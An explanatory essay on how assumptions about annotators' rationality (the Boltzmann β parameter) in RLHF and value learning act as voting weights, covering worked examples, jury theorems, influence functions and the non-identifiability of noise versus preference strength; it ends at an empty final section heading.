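# How assumptions about human rationality and noise decide whose values count in value learning

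## Inferring values from imperfect choices

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people want from their behavior, especially their choices, so that no programmer has to write the goal down. The result is usually a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is according to a person's values. Economists call this number utility. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which helped turn programs that only continue a text into assistants such as ChatGPT. RLHF relies mostly on comparisons, in which an annotator, a person whose judgments serve as training data, reads two answers to the same request and picks the one they judge better.

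Annotators often disagree about which answer is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One answer lists considerations in 356 words, while the other takes 53 words and comes down to "it depends on the person". Suppose two of three annotators pick the short answer and one picks the long. The system must still give each answer a single score, and its developers will train the assistant towards whatever scores higher. The annotator who picked the long answer may have misread something or may simply like detail, but the three choices look the same in either case.

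### Why a learner needs a model of error

The simplest assumption is that people always choose what they value more. Each choice then requires the reward function to score the chosen answer at least as high as the rejected one. In the necklace case, two annotators chose the short answer and the third chose the long one. Only equal rewards satisfy all three constraints, and equal rewards don't reflect the two-to-one vote. If the chosen answer must score strictly higher, no reward function satisfies all three.

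A single person can also be inconsistent, answering one question differently on Monday and on Friday, or preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. A dataset of ten thousand comparisons will almost certainly contain some such contradictions, so a learner that assumes people never make errors is of little use with real people.

The usual remedy is to treat choice as a matter of probability. Better options are likelier, but worse ones still have a chance. In the standard version, Boltzmann-rational choice, the probability that a person picks option c from a set of options is

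P(c) = exp(β × r(c)) / [sum of exp(β × r(c′)) over every option c′ in the set]

where r(c) is the reward of c by that person's values. The exponential turns each reward into a positive weight, and the division makes the weights add up to one. The parameter β, here called consistency, expresses how strongly the person's choices follow their own reward. At β = 0 all options are equally likely and the choices carry no information. As β grows without limit, the best option takes all the probability, and the rigid constraints of perfect choice return.

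With only two options, x and y, the formula shrinks. Dividing top and bottom by exp(β × r(x)) leaves

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r(x) − r(y)))) = σ(β × reward gap)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the gap is zero. This is the Bradley–Terry model. If x is better than y by one unit of reward, a person with β = 0.5 picks x with probability 0.62, a person with β = 1 with probability 0.73, and a person with β = 3 with probability 0.95.

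In this model, errors become rarer as the gap in value between the options grows. At β = 1, people choose the better option 52% of the time when the gap is 0.1 and 99% of the time when it is 5. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2017 variant in which annotators follow the formula 90% of the time and otherwise choose at random, so about 5% of choices are wrong even when the gap is very large.

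One derivation of the Boltzmann formula, which Kaufmann and colleagues set out, starts from perception. A person sees each option's reward with a random disturbance added and picks whatever looks best at that moment. If the disturbances follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the Boltzmann formula follows exactly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give another derivation in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They imagine a person who settles for options that are on average within some margin of the best, and they show that the Boltzmann formula is the distribution that requires the fewest further assumptions. A wider margin means a lower β. Both derivations treat errors as scatter around the person's own reward, so they don't cover bias, which is a systematic pull away from that reward.

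### Fitting a reward to choices

The learner sees choices but neither the rewards nor β, so whoever builds the model must choose a number b, the assumed rationality, to use in place of β. Given b, the learner can calculate the likelihood of any candidate reward function, which is the probability of the observed choices if that function were the true one. If each choice depends only on the reward and not on the other choices, the likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of the likelihoods of the individual choices.

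In the necklace case, let g be the short answer's reward minus the long one's, and set b = 1. The likelihood of two choices for the short answer and one for the long is σ(g) × σ(g) × σ(−g). This is 0.125 at g = 0, 0.092 at g = 2, and 0.148 at g = 0.69, where it peaks. Maximum-likelihood fitting therefore picks g = 0.69, which gives the short answer a two-in-three chance of being chosen, the same as the share of annotators who chose it. Training a large reward model is the same search over millions of adjustable numbers, using the logarithm of the likelihood to turn the long product into a sum.

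A Bayesian learner starts by giving each candidate a prior, which is its probability before the learner sees any data. It then multiplies each prior by the candidate's likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose the only two candidates are "short is better by 1" and "long is better by 1", and they start with even odds. One vote on each side cancels out, leaving a single vote for the short answer. The learner is then 62% sure that the short answer is better if b = 0.5, 73% sure if b = 1, and 95% sure if b = 3. The annotators and their votes are the same in all three calculations, so the difference in confidence comes entirely from the value of b that the modeller assumed.

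### From the psychology of choice to RLHF

The mathematics is older than the field of AI. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled people as comparing quantities that they perceive imprecisely. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave every item a positive strength and set the chance that one item beats another to its strength divided by their combined strength. Writing strength as exp(r) turns their rule into the two-option formula above, with β = 1. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the many-option version from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available.

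AI researchers came to the formula through work on robots. Early work on learning rewards from demonstrations assumed that the demonstrator was optimal. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, recount how several groups then adopted the noisy model independently and for different reasons. Jeon and colleagues extended it further, arguing that almost any behaviour counts as a choice from a set of options that may never have been stated. For example, a person who switches a robot off has chosen for it to stop rather than carry on, and the same formula treats that choice as evidence about reward.

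RLHF for language models uses the two-option case. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, divides the basic pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons from people and fit a reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for each answer. Finally they adjust the assistant by reinforcement learning so that its answers earn high scores. The quantity that the second step minimises, for each comparison, is

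−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

It has no β, which amounts to setting β = 1 for every annotator and every comparison. Ghosal and colleagues found that earlier papers also either left β out or fixed it by rule of thumb. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) still describes β as typically a constant that reflects "assumed uniform annotator reliability".

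### Actual consistency and assumed rationality

Consistency β is a property of a person, or at least of a person doing a particular task, and assumed rationality b is the value a modeller fixes, guesses or estimates for it. The distinction matters because b can be wrong, but many papers write β for both. Some use the inverse, 1/β, and call it temperature.

Ghosal and colleagues worked out what happens then. At b = 0 the learner's beliefs don't change, and as b rises it concentrates its belief on fewer reward functions. This does little harm if the person never errs, since the true reward stays among the best-fitting candidates whatever b is. But it can do serious harm when the person does err, because each mistaken choice makes the true reward look less likely, by a factor that grows exponentially with b. In the two-option case, if the true rewards differ by 1, choosing the worse option has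 probability 0.27 under b = 1 but less than 0.05 under b = 3.

They then tested this on simulated people in small grid worlds, where the reward depended on the colours of the squares. One learner assumed the default, β = 1, another knew the true β, and a third estimated it by first watching the simulated person pursue a reward that the learner already knew. (Some step like this is necessary because β and the scale of the reward appear in the formula only as a product.) The learner that estimated β did about as well as the one that knew it, and when choices were very noisy, it did clearly better than the one that used the default. Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it, and they advise erring on the low side.

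That advice is sound for the problem it addresses, recovering one person's reward, but it is less clear that it carries over to a group. Lowering b for one member while leaving the others unchanged is not only cautious about that member's data but also changes how the members stand relative to each other.

A third quantity is also often called β. In the last step of RLHF, developers reward high scores but penalise the assistant for drifting too far from its starting point. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write the weight of that penalty as 1/β, so a larger β pushes the assistant harder towards high-scoring answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, β usually stands for the penalty weight itself, so a larger β keeps the assistant closer to its starting point. Under either convention, β sets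 how the assistant should behave once the scores exist and doesn't measure how reliably anyone chose. It can still make the earlier steps matter more because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a strong push towards high scores turns even a small gap between two scores into a large shift in what the assistant produces.

### One truth or several sets of values

The discussion so far has referred to "the reward", which is a tolerable simplification for a single annotator. When three annotators disagree, the phrase could mean two quite different things.

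Disagreement between annotators can be interpreted in two ways. The first assumes that one reply is in fact better and that each annotator judges this with some error, so disagreement is measurement noise. Halpern and colleagues describe this as the implicit view behind standard reward modelling, in which annotators are interchangeable. The second assumes that each annotator has their own reward function, so two people can disagree without either making a mistake, and fitting one score to all of them is a way of settling a conflict between their values.

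For some questions, it is clear whether disagreement reflects error or different values. Lambert contrasts asking who is president of the United States, which has a right answer, with asking which of two poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. But comparison data are not sorted this way, and agreement rates alone cannot distinguish error from different values. Kaufmann and colleagues report that annotators in one well-known instruction-following project agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If, for simplicity, all pairs are equally hard, annotators who share the same values and each pick the better answer 84% of the time will agree at that rate, since 0.84² + 0.16² is about 0.73. Annotators who never err will also agree at that rate if 84% of them prefer one answer in each pair and 16% prefer the other.

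Reading the disputed pairs gives more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues took two datasets of roughly ten and twelve thousand comparisons, each judged by three to five people, and set aside cases of slight preference. Annotators still disagreed on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. They examined samples of these pairs by hand and traced more than 75% of the disagreements to matters such as length, complexity or a vague request. Errors in the answers contributed to 14% of the sampled disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. Some disputes go well beyond style. When asked about acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically, one reply in a pair lists some and the other rejects the idea.

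These figures are evidence against treating all disagreement as noise, but they don't show how much of it is noise. The researchers inferred the causes from the texts rather than asking the annotators, one pair could have several causes, and two coders often labelled the same pair differently (their agreement, corrected for chance, was just under 0.6, where 1 is perfect). Even an annotator with a real preference for brevity can make mistakes. Still, the reward models the researchers trained on these data favoured one response in disputed pairs about as strongly as in pairs on which people agreed.

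Developers can respond by fitting a pooled model, with one reward function for everyone's choices, or by fitting a separate model for each person and combining the models afterwards. Kaufmann and colleagues note that pooling is more common. Combining separate models makes the conflict explicit but does not resolve it, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that "ethical preference aggregation remains an open problem".

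On the instrument reading, b sets how far the learner trusts a measurement. Horter and colleagues, for example, lower b for comparisons that a language model rates as likely to reflect a cognitive bias, so those comparisons count for less in the learned reward. A person who fell for a trick question about probability loses nothing by this, provided the rating is right. But the annotator who wanted the long answer about necklaces may have made no error, and the developer must still assign a b to that choice. This raises the question of what b does when values differ.

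## How assumed rationality becomes voting weight

When a learner only has to decide which of two answers is better, b works as a number of votes. Suppose, as in the necklace example, that the learner knows only that the gap between answers x and y is either +1 or −1, and starts with even odds. Several people then vote once each, with v = +1 for x and v = −1 for y.

If the gap is +1, a person with assumed rationality b votes for x with probability σ(b). If the gap is −1, that probability is σ(−b). The ratio between them is exp(b), because σ(z)/σ(−z) = exp(z) for any z. A vote for x therefore multiplies the odds that x is better by exp(b), and a vote for y divides them by the same factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

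log odds that x is better = b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + … + bₙvₙ

The learner favours x when the sum is positive and y when it is negative. This is a weighted majority vote in which b is each person's weight. One person at b = 3 who votes for x outvotes five people at b = 0.5 who vote for y, since 3 − 2.5 leaves +0.5 and the learner ends up 62% sure of x. A sixth vote for y at b = 0.5 would bring the sum to zero, and a seventh would make the learner favour y.

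The sum does not include a person's actual consistency, β, so someone the modeller wrongly rates at 3 outvotes the same five people. Setting b = 1 for everyone, as standard reward modelling in effect does, gives every vote equal weight. The size of the gap between x and y does not affect relative weights, because a gap of two units doubles every person's weight.

### The log-odds rule for juries

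Voting theorists derived the same weights without any model of reward. They asked how a group choosing between two options should combine its members' votes to be right as often as possible, given each member's competence, the probability p that they pick the correct option. The answer, usually credited to Nitzan and Paroush's *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), is a weighted majority in which each person's weight is log(p/(1 − p)), the log odds that they are correct. In the example above, a person with consistency β is correct with probability σ(β), so their log odds are β. The Bayesian learner therefore applies the Nitzan–Paroush rule if b equals each person's true β.

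The proof in *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) compares two probabilities for any pattern of votes: that everyone who voted for x is right and everyone who voted for y is wrong, and the reverse. Their ratio is the product of p/(1 − p) over the x voters, divided by the same product over the y voters. The logarithm of this ratio is the weighted sum. No rule can do better than picking the side with the larger probability for every pattern.

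Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, give an example of how the weights improve accuracy. Two members of a five-person group are right 90% of the time and the other three are right 60% of the time. The group is right 90.0% of the time if one of the best members decides alone, 87.7% under simple majority, and 92.7% under the log-odds weights. Under these weights, the two strong members decide whenever they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't.

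A person's power to change the result depends on the other voters' weights as well as their own. Shapley and Grofman take three people with competences of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, whose weights in natural logarithms are 0.20, 0.41 and 0.85. The third outweighs the other two together, so the best rule makes that person a dictator. If the first person improves to 0.65, their weight rises to 0.62, no single member can outvote the other two, and the best rule becomes simple majority. The second person's weight is still 0.41, but their vote, which could never change the result before, now matters as much as anyone's. *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) gives the smallest case, a panel of two experts of unequal competence, both better than chance. The weaker expert has a positive weight but never changes a decision, so the panel is right exactly as often as the stronger expert alone.

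The rule requires both options to be equally likely to be correct at the outset, though Berend and Kontorovich regard this as easy to correct for. It also requires each person's errors to be independent of everyone else's, which is harder to secure. Shapley and Grofman construct a group of three in which exactly one member is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which. A unanimous vote in that group is always mistaken, and no set of weights can account for this. Among annotators, a shared habit is the more likely problem. If five people all pick the longer answer without reading either, the rule counts all five votes even though together they provide little more evidence than one.

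The abstract of Nitzan and Paroush's paper describes the members as having "identical objectives" and differing only in ability, which is the most important condition for value learning. A jury has a fact to find, but if A likes long answers and B likes short ones, neither has a probability of being correct in the required sense, so the proof doesn't justify weighting either by log odds. Shapley and Grofman offer one way to extend the idea, by defining the correct choice as whatever a majority of an infinitely large population would pick. A person's competence then becomes their tendency to side with the majority, so someone with perfectly stable minority values would have a competence below one half and a negative weight.

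Even for a proper jury, weight understates how much the consistent members contribute over many decisions. Berend and Kontorovich bound the group's chance of error by what they call the committee potential, to which each person adds (p − ½) × log(p/(1 − p)), and the chance of error falls as the total grows. A person at β = 3 adds 1.36 and a person at β = 0.5 adds 0.06, a ratio of about 22 to 1, although their weights differ by only 6 to 1. The consistent person's vote counts for more and is also right more often, and both effects carry over to reward models.

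### Influence in a pooled model

A reward model learns from many labels per person, and it must estimate the size of a gap as well as its direction. Let wᵢ be person i's own reward gap between x and y, positive if they prefer x, and let that person label the pair nᵢ times. They pick x in a share σ(βᵢwᵢ) of their labels. A pooled model has a single gap w for everybody and predicts a share of σ(bᵢw). Maximum-likelihood fitting moves w until

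Σ nᵢ bᵢ [σ(βᵢwᵢ) − σ(bᵢw)] = 0

where Σ adds up over people. The bracket is the difference between how often a person picks x and how often the model expects them to. Each person pulls w in the direction of that difference, with a force proportional to their number of labels and to the b that the modeller gave them.

For small gaps the S-curve is close to a straight line, σ(z) ≈ ½ + z/4. Substituting this removes the halves and the quarters, and leaves

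w ≈ Σ nᵢ bᵢ βᵢ wᵢ / Σ nᵢ bᵢ²

The denominator is the same for everyone, so person i's influence weight is proportional to nᵢ × bᵢ × βᵢ, the product of their number of labels, assumed rationality and actual consistency. If everyone labels the same mix of questions, the formula also applies to a reward built from several features, such as accuracy and brevity. Then wᵢ and w are lists with one coefficient per feature, and the formula holds for each coefficient.

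The modeller directly controls only b, the assumed consistency of each person's choices, and not β, their true consistency. Giving everyone the same b rescales the fitted reward but doesn't affect people's relative influence, which is proportional to β if they provide equal numbers of labels. Consistent people therefore have more influence even if the modeller has never heard of β, because inconsistent people's random choices partly cancel out. If the modeller instead sets each b to the person's true β, β enters twice and influence is proportional to β², so someone six times as consistent as a neighbour has 36 times the influence.

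Weighting by the square of β has a good statistical basis. If a person has consistency β and a small gap, an estimate of that gap from n labels has a variance of about 4/(nβ²). The standard way to combine several measurements of one quantity is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, here proportional to nβ². This gives the most precise estimate when everyone has the same gap, but when the gaps differ, it gives an average that puts much more weight on the people whose values are easiest to measure.

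Some published methods use such individual weights. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *am-ELO*, rank language models from people's votes between pairs of answers and estimate an ability θ for each annotator alongside the models' scores. During fitting, a vote's influence on a model's score is θ times the difference between the actual and predicted result, so θ replaces b in the equation above. An annotator whose votes tend to run against the overall ranking can receive a negative θ, so that each of their votes counts for the model they voted against. The paper recommends warning or excluding annotators whose θ falls below a threshold. Exclusion reduces the remaining factor, the number of labels, to zero.

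### Three people and one comparison

In a worked example, three labelers label the same pair equally often. A has β = 3 and prefers x by one unit of reward, while B and C have β = 0.5 and each prefer y by one unit.

The three true gaps average (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −0.33, which puts y ahead. A developer could reach this figure by inferring each person's reward separately, if there were a way to establish that one unit means the same to A as to B. The pooled model puts x ahead instead, with a fitted gap of +0.28 when b = 1 for everyone and +0.68 when each b is set to the true β. It does so even though two of the three people prefer y and all three preferences are equally strong.

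The b = 1 result follows from the label counts. If each person gives 100 labels, A picks x about 95 times, and B and C pick it about 38 times each. That makes 171 of 300 labels for x, or 57%, which the model reproduces accurately, since σ(0.28) is 0.57. x gets most of the labels even though only A prefers it, because B and C often choose against their own preference and A rarely does.

The small-gap formula gets the direction right but overstates both results, giving +0.67 for b = 1 and +0.89 for b = β. At β × gap = 3, the straight-line approximation implies that A picks x 125% of the time, while the real curve levels off below 100%. This levelling off limits how much influence a person can gain by being consistent when b is shared. A total of four people like B and C is enough to put y ahead of x, and five would be enough even if A never made an error, because A can at most choose x in every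 label.

With b set to β, that limit disappears. It takes 23 people at β = 0.5 to outvote A and put y ahead, and the number grows without bound as A's β rises, because A's labels keep gaining weight even after they have stopped changing. The single vote at the start needed only seven people, but this figure covers many labels. Each of B's labels still has a sixth of the weight of one of A's, and more of B's labels cancel each other out, since they split 62 to 38 while A's split 95 to 5.

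Changing the number of labels could offset this. With b = 1, B and C would each need to supply somewhat less than twice as many labels as A to bring the fitted gap to zero, and with b = β, they would each need about 11 times as many. Few projects set label counts for this purpose. Annotators who work faster or stay longer contribute more labels, and so have more influence over the reward under the formula.

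### Why the most consistent person isn't always the most informative

A label's weight also differs from how much a learner can find out from it. A higher β always helps the learner tell which option is better, but it helps the learner tell how much better only up to a point.

Statisticians measure the second kind of usefulness by Fisher information, which expresses how sharply the likelihood falls as a candidate value moves away from the truth. After n labels, the typical error of the estimated gap is roughly 1 divided by the square root of n times the information per label. For a learner that knows β, one label about a gap g carries information

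β² × σ(βg) × (1 − σ(βg))

The factor β² grows with consistency. The rest of the product is the variance of the vote, which is ¼ when the choice is a coin flip and shrinks towards zero as the choice becomes predictable. For a fixed gap, the product peaks where β × g is about 2.4, a level at which the person picks the better option 92% of the time. For a gap of one unit, the three quantities compare as follows:

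| Consistency β | Chance of picking the better option | Weight of a vote on which is better | Information about the size of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 73% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 2.4 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 95% | 3 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 10 | 0.005 |

A hundred labels from the person at β = 10 will almost certainly all favour the better option. They show clearly which option is better, but not by how much, because a gap of 2 or 20 would have produced the same labels. The person at β = 2.4 picks the worse option about eight times in a hundred, and we can use that rate to estimate the gap to within about 0.15. The person at β = 0.5 picks the worse option often, but so many of those choices are due to random noise that the typical error in the estimate is about 0.4.

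Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, built a method on this effect. Their learner chooses which "teacher", a person who supplies comparisons, to ask. Before each question, it calculates how accurate its beliefs about the reward are likely to be after each teacher's answer, then asks the teacher with the best expected result. They used two measures of accuracy, the average squared distance between believed and true reward coefficients and the probability that the learner assigns to the true ones.

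The researchers tested the method on simulated restaurant recommendations. Each restaurant had a score from 1 to 10 for cleanliness and another for spiciness, and was either vegan-friendly or not. The reward was a weighted sum of these features, with each coefficient between −10 and 10. The 21 teachers had β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The researchers did 100 runs, each with a new true reward, and in each run the learner asked 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants.

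Choosing teachers by expected accuracy did better than always asking the one with the highest β, asking one at random, or always asking one with β = 1. At first the learner favoured teachers with high β, whose answers quickly settled which features were good or bad. Later it shifted to noisier teachers, whose mistakes showed how much each feature mattered.

How far this generalises depends on the scale of the rewards. With those coefficients and feature scores, two random restaurants typically differ by about 30 units, so a teacher at β = 0.2 would already pick the better one more than 99% of the time. The most consistent teachers in the simulation were close to error-free on most questions, so comparing against them favoured noisier teachers. When β × gap is typically well below 2.4, as it would be for annotators who find most pairs hard to separate, the more consistent person is also more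 informative.

A more important limitation here is Barnett and colleagues' assumption that the learner knows every teacher's β and that all teachers share one reward function. They leave differing rewards to future work, and mention that teachers might disagree about restaurants because of individual taste. Under their assumption, the learner treats an answer that goes against the emerging consensus as a mistake, and therefore as evidence that the gap is small. It would do the same if the answer came from a teacher who really dislikes spicy food, and would record a mild shared preference where there were two strong opposing ones.

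Choosing whom to ask also affects influence by changing how many labels each teacher gives. A learner that puts most of its questions to a few teachers raises their nᵢ, and if their values differ from other people's, the pooled reward moves towards theirs. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2024) presents a method that chooses the question and the teacher together, aiming for the set of labels that carries the most information about the reward as a whole. The method lets β vary by topic as well as by person, since someone may be reliable on economics and erratic on music, and weights each answer by the β for that person and topic. It estimates the shared reward more accurately than methods that choose only the questions or only the teachers. But the reward is still shared, so the model represents differences between people only as differences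 in reliability.

Assumed rationality can also affect the kind of evidence a learner seeks. Ghosal and colleagues compared demonstrations, in which a person performs a task, with comparisons, in which a person chooses between two ways of doing it. Comparisons were more informative at low β, and demonstrations were more informative at higher β. A learner that assumes the wrong b for someone may therefore request the less informative kind of evidence from that person, as well as misinterpret what it receives.

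### What one label changes

Weight and information come together when one asks how far a single label moves the result. Influence functions, a tool from robust statistics, answer this without refitting the model. They estimate how the fitted values would change if one data point counted for slightly more. For a pooled gap w, adding one more label v from a person with assumed rationality b shifts w by approximately

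b × v × (1 − σ(b × v × w)) / total information

The term in brackets is the probability the model gave to the other answer, so it measures how surprising the label is. The total in the denominator is the sum of b² × σ(bw) × (1 − σ(bw)) over all labels so far. A label therefore moves the result further if it has a high weight, if the model gave it a low probability, or if the existing data provide little information about the gap.

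Suppose A, B and C have each given 100 labels and the modeller has set b = β. One more vote by A for x, which the model expects, raises the fitted gap by 0.003. A vote by B for y lowers it by about the same amount. But if A votes for y by mistake, the gap falls by 0.025, about nine times as much as for B's sincere vote. When a person is assumed to be highly rational, their typical labels have a large combined effect on the fit, and each of their rare errors distorts it a lot. This is the single-label version of the harm that Ghosal and colleagues found from overestimating β.

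Whether such a shift changes which option wins depends on how close the contest is. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), Huang, Shen and colleagues measured this for Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. They used influence scores to find the votes whose removal would do most to reverse two models' positions, removed those votes, and refit the Bradley–Terry scores to confirm that the positions reversed.

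Removing 2 of 57,477 Arena votes changed the top-ranked model. In both votes, a version of GPT-4 in second place had lost to a model ranked below fortieth, and without those losses it moved up to first. The Arena's formula gave these votes the same weight as any other decisive vote. They mattered because the results were so unexpected and the top two models had almost equal scores. On MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert annotators, changing the leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. Huang and colleagues searched for the most damaging removals, so these are worst cases, and losing votes at random would not necessarily have the same effect. The results do show that votes with equal weight can have very unequal influence on the outcome.

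Reward models for RLHF have millions of adjustable numbers instead of a single gap, but the same principle applies. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how each training label affects a reward model's errors on a separate set of comparisons, the validation set. Their score is

influence of a label = −(slope of the validation error) × H⁻¹ × (slope of the label's own error)

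Each slope is a list with one entry per adjustable number. H is the many-dimensional counterpart of the total information above, and it describes how strongly the whole training set constrains those numbers. A positive score means that giving the label more weight would increase the validation error. For a language model, H is too large to invert exactly, so Min and colleagues use an approximation and compress each slope from 42 million entries to about 65,000.

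To test whether the scores could find biased labels, the researchers took 15,000 comparisons from a public dataset in which annotators had judged how helpful an assistant's answers were, and altered 6.6% of the labels to favour the longer answer. For validation, they used comparisons in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. Given one altered and one unaltered label chosen at random, the method ranked the altered one as more harmful 80% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they ran the method on the original labels, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 labels it ranked as most harmful to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random.

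This is useful evidence that influence scores can help find mistakes, but reviewers judged another 38 of the flagged labels correct and 15 to be ties. The validation set also determines what counts as harm. An annotator who wanted the detailed answer about necklaces would score badly against a validation set in which the preferred answers are short, even if they had read both replies carefully.

Min and colleagues made this dependence explicit in a further experiment with two simulated labellers. Alice, an expert, labelled a small validation set, and Bob, a non-expert, labelled a large training set. Both saw the same scores for each answer's correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and neither made random errors. They differed only in how they weighted these qualities. Min and colleagues then used influence scores to separate Bob's helpful labels from his harmful ones and adjusted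 his weights accordingly, which raised his agreement with Alice by about 16 percentage points.

The researchers call Alice's weights optimal because they scored best on a separate benchmark. The influence calculation itself does not identify her as the expert. If Bob had labelled the validation set and Alice the training set, the same procedure would have marked her labels as harmful wherever the two disagreed and adjusted her priorities towards his.

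## Why noise and strength of preference look alike

The calculations so far took each person's β as given (3 for A, and 0.5 for B and C). A developer has only people's choices, and can't determine β from those alone.

In the two-option formula, P(x over y) = σ(β × reward gap), β and the gap appear only as a product. If we double β and halve every reward, the product stays the same for every pair of options, and so does every choice probability. The same holds for choices among many options, because each term exp(β × r) is also unchanged. Statisticians call such quantities non-identifiable, because different values give the same choice probabilities and collecting more data can't tell them apart.

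Suppose an annotator picks the short answer about necklaces 73% of the time, which means that the strength of their preference multiplied by β, a measure of how carefully they choose, equals 1. They may prefer the short answer by one unit and judge with β = 1. They may prefer it by four units but rush, with β = 0.25, or prefer it by only 0.25 units but judge meticulously, with β = 4. All three cases produce the same 73%, so we can't tell from these choices alone whether the annotator has a strong preference or chooses carefully.

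Other models of choice have the same problem. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies reward models that predict an average reward and a spread for each answer. It proves that multiplying every average and spread by the same positive number leaves all preference probabilities unchanged. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) describes the same ambiguity for a learner that watches several players compete and notes that assuming the wrong temperature puts the recovered rewards on the wrong scale.

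The wrong scale often does little harm when an assistant serves only one person. If that person's choices show a product of 3 for accuracy and 1 for brevity, accuracy matters three times as much to them as brevity, whatever their β is, and the assistant can act on that ratio. The scale matters more when a developer combines several people's rewards.

A rule about scale can make the split between weights and temperature unique. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which presents a method for personalizing models, requires a user's weights on different qualities to be non-negative and add up to one. A user with products of 3 and 1 then gets weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and a temperature of 0.25. A user with products of 0.6 and 0.2 gets the same weights and a temperature of 1.25. The rule produces a unique split only because it gives every user the same total weight. The second user may in fact be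 just as careful as the first and care less about both qualities.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose Dana and Eli each compare x and y many times. Dana picks x 69% of the time and Eli picks it 35% of the time, which gives products of +0.8 and −0.6. The table shows two of the many ways to split these products.

| | Choices for x | β × gap | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 69% | +0.8 | β = 1, gap +0.8 | β = 4, gap +0.2 |
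| Eli | 35% | −0.6 | β = 1, gap −0.6 | β = 1, gap −0.6 |
| Average gap | | | +0.1 | −0.2 |

A developer who wants the highest average reward should pick x in World 1 and y in World 2. More labels would make the estimates of +0.8 and −0.6 more precise but wouldn't show which world is real. The worlds needn't differ as much as they do in the table, since y has the higher average whenever Dana's β is more than a third higher than Eli's.

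A pooled model with b = 1 for both people estimates a gap of +0.09 and favours x in both worlds. This is a mistake in World 2, but neither the training data nor the model's accuracy at predicting new choices would reveal it.

The example assumes that one unit of reward means the same for Dana as for Eli. That is an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that one person's gain is larger or smaller than another's. Someone who rejects such comparisons can't say which world is real or that Dana is four times as consistent as Eli. β measures consistency per unit of reward, so comparing two people's β also requires a common unit.

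### Scale heterogeneity in economics

Economists who study consumers' and travellers' choices met this problem well before AI researchers did. In their models, an option's utility is a weighted sum of its attributes, such as price and travel time, plus a random term. They call the inverse of the random term's size the scale, which plays the role of β. When scale differs between people, they call this scale heterogeneity. Some early work, including a 1993 paper by Swait and Louviere, tied scale to observable features of the respondent or the setting.

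Later researchers tried to estimate differences in scale that no observed variable explains. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010) considered the argument that much of the apparent variety in tastes is a pure scale effect. On that view, all of a person's weights go up or down together because some people choose more randomly than others. They built a model that allows for differences in both taste and scale, and compared it with simpler ones on ten data sets.

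Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, call attempts to separate scale from taste "misguided". People's choices determine only the product of the two, even if the model gives each its own term. Hess and Rose argue that when a model with a separate scale term fits better, it does so because it lets the product vary more flexibly across people, so the better fit doesn't show that some people's choices are noisier.

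In *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, Hess and Train (2017) use buyers of efficient appliances to explain the difficulty. People who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to cheap financing because they like a bargain. People who dislike borrowing may want the rebate and ignore the loan, which lowers the correlation between the two coefficients. Differences in scale raise it, since a less noisy buyer has larger coefficients on everything. If a researcher estimates a correlation of 0.3 between the coefficients, they cannot work out from the choices how much each of the three causes contributed.

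Both papers deal with differences that the researcher can't link to anything observed. Hess and Rose accept that scale may be separable when a model also includes other measurements that depend on it. They don't object in principle to tying scale to observed characteristics, but warn that unmodelled differences in taste can still distort the result. If older respondents have smaller coefficients, for example, they may choose more noisily or care less about the attributes in the survey.

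Economists can often avoid the problem because they want a ratio, such as how much a traveller would pay to save ten minutes. Dividing the time coefficient by the cost coefficient cancels the scale, but averaging several people's rewards does not.

Hess and Train also define scale as how much the factors in a model affect a person's choices relative to the factors left out. An annotator with a nickel allergy may reliably prefer answers about necklaces that mention the metal's purity. If a model records only length and tone, this annotator's choices will look close to random. β is then low because the modeller left out a feature the annotator cares about, not because the annotator was careless.

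### What looks like noise in recent measurements

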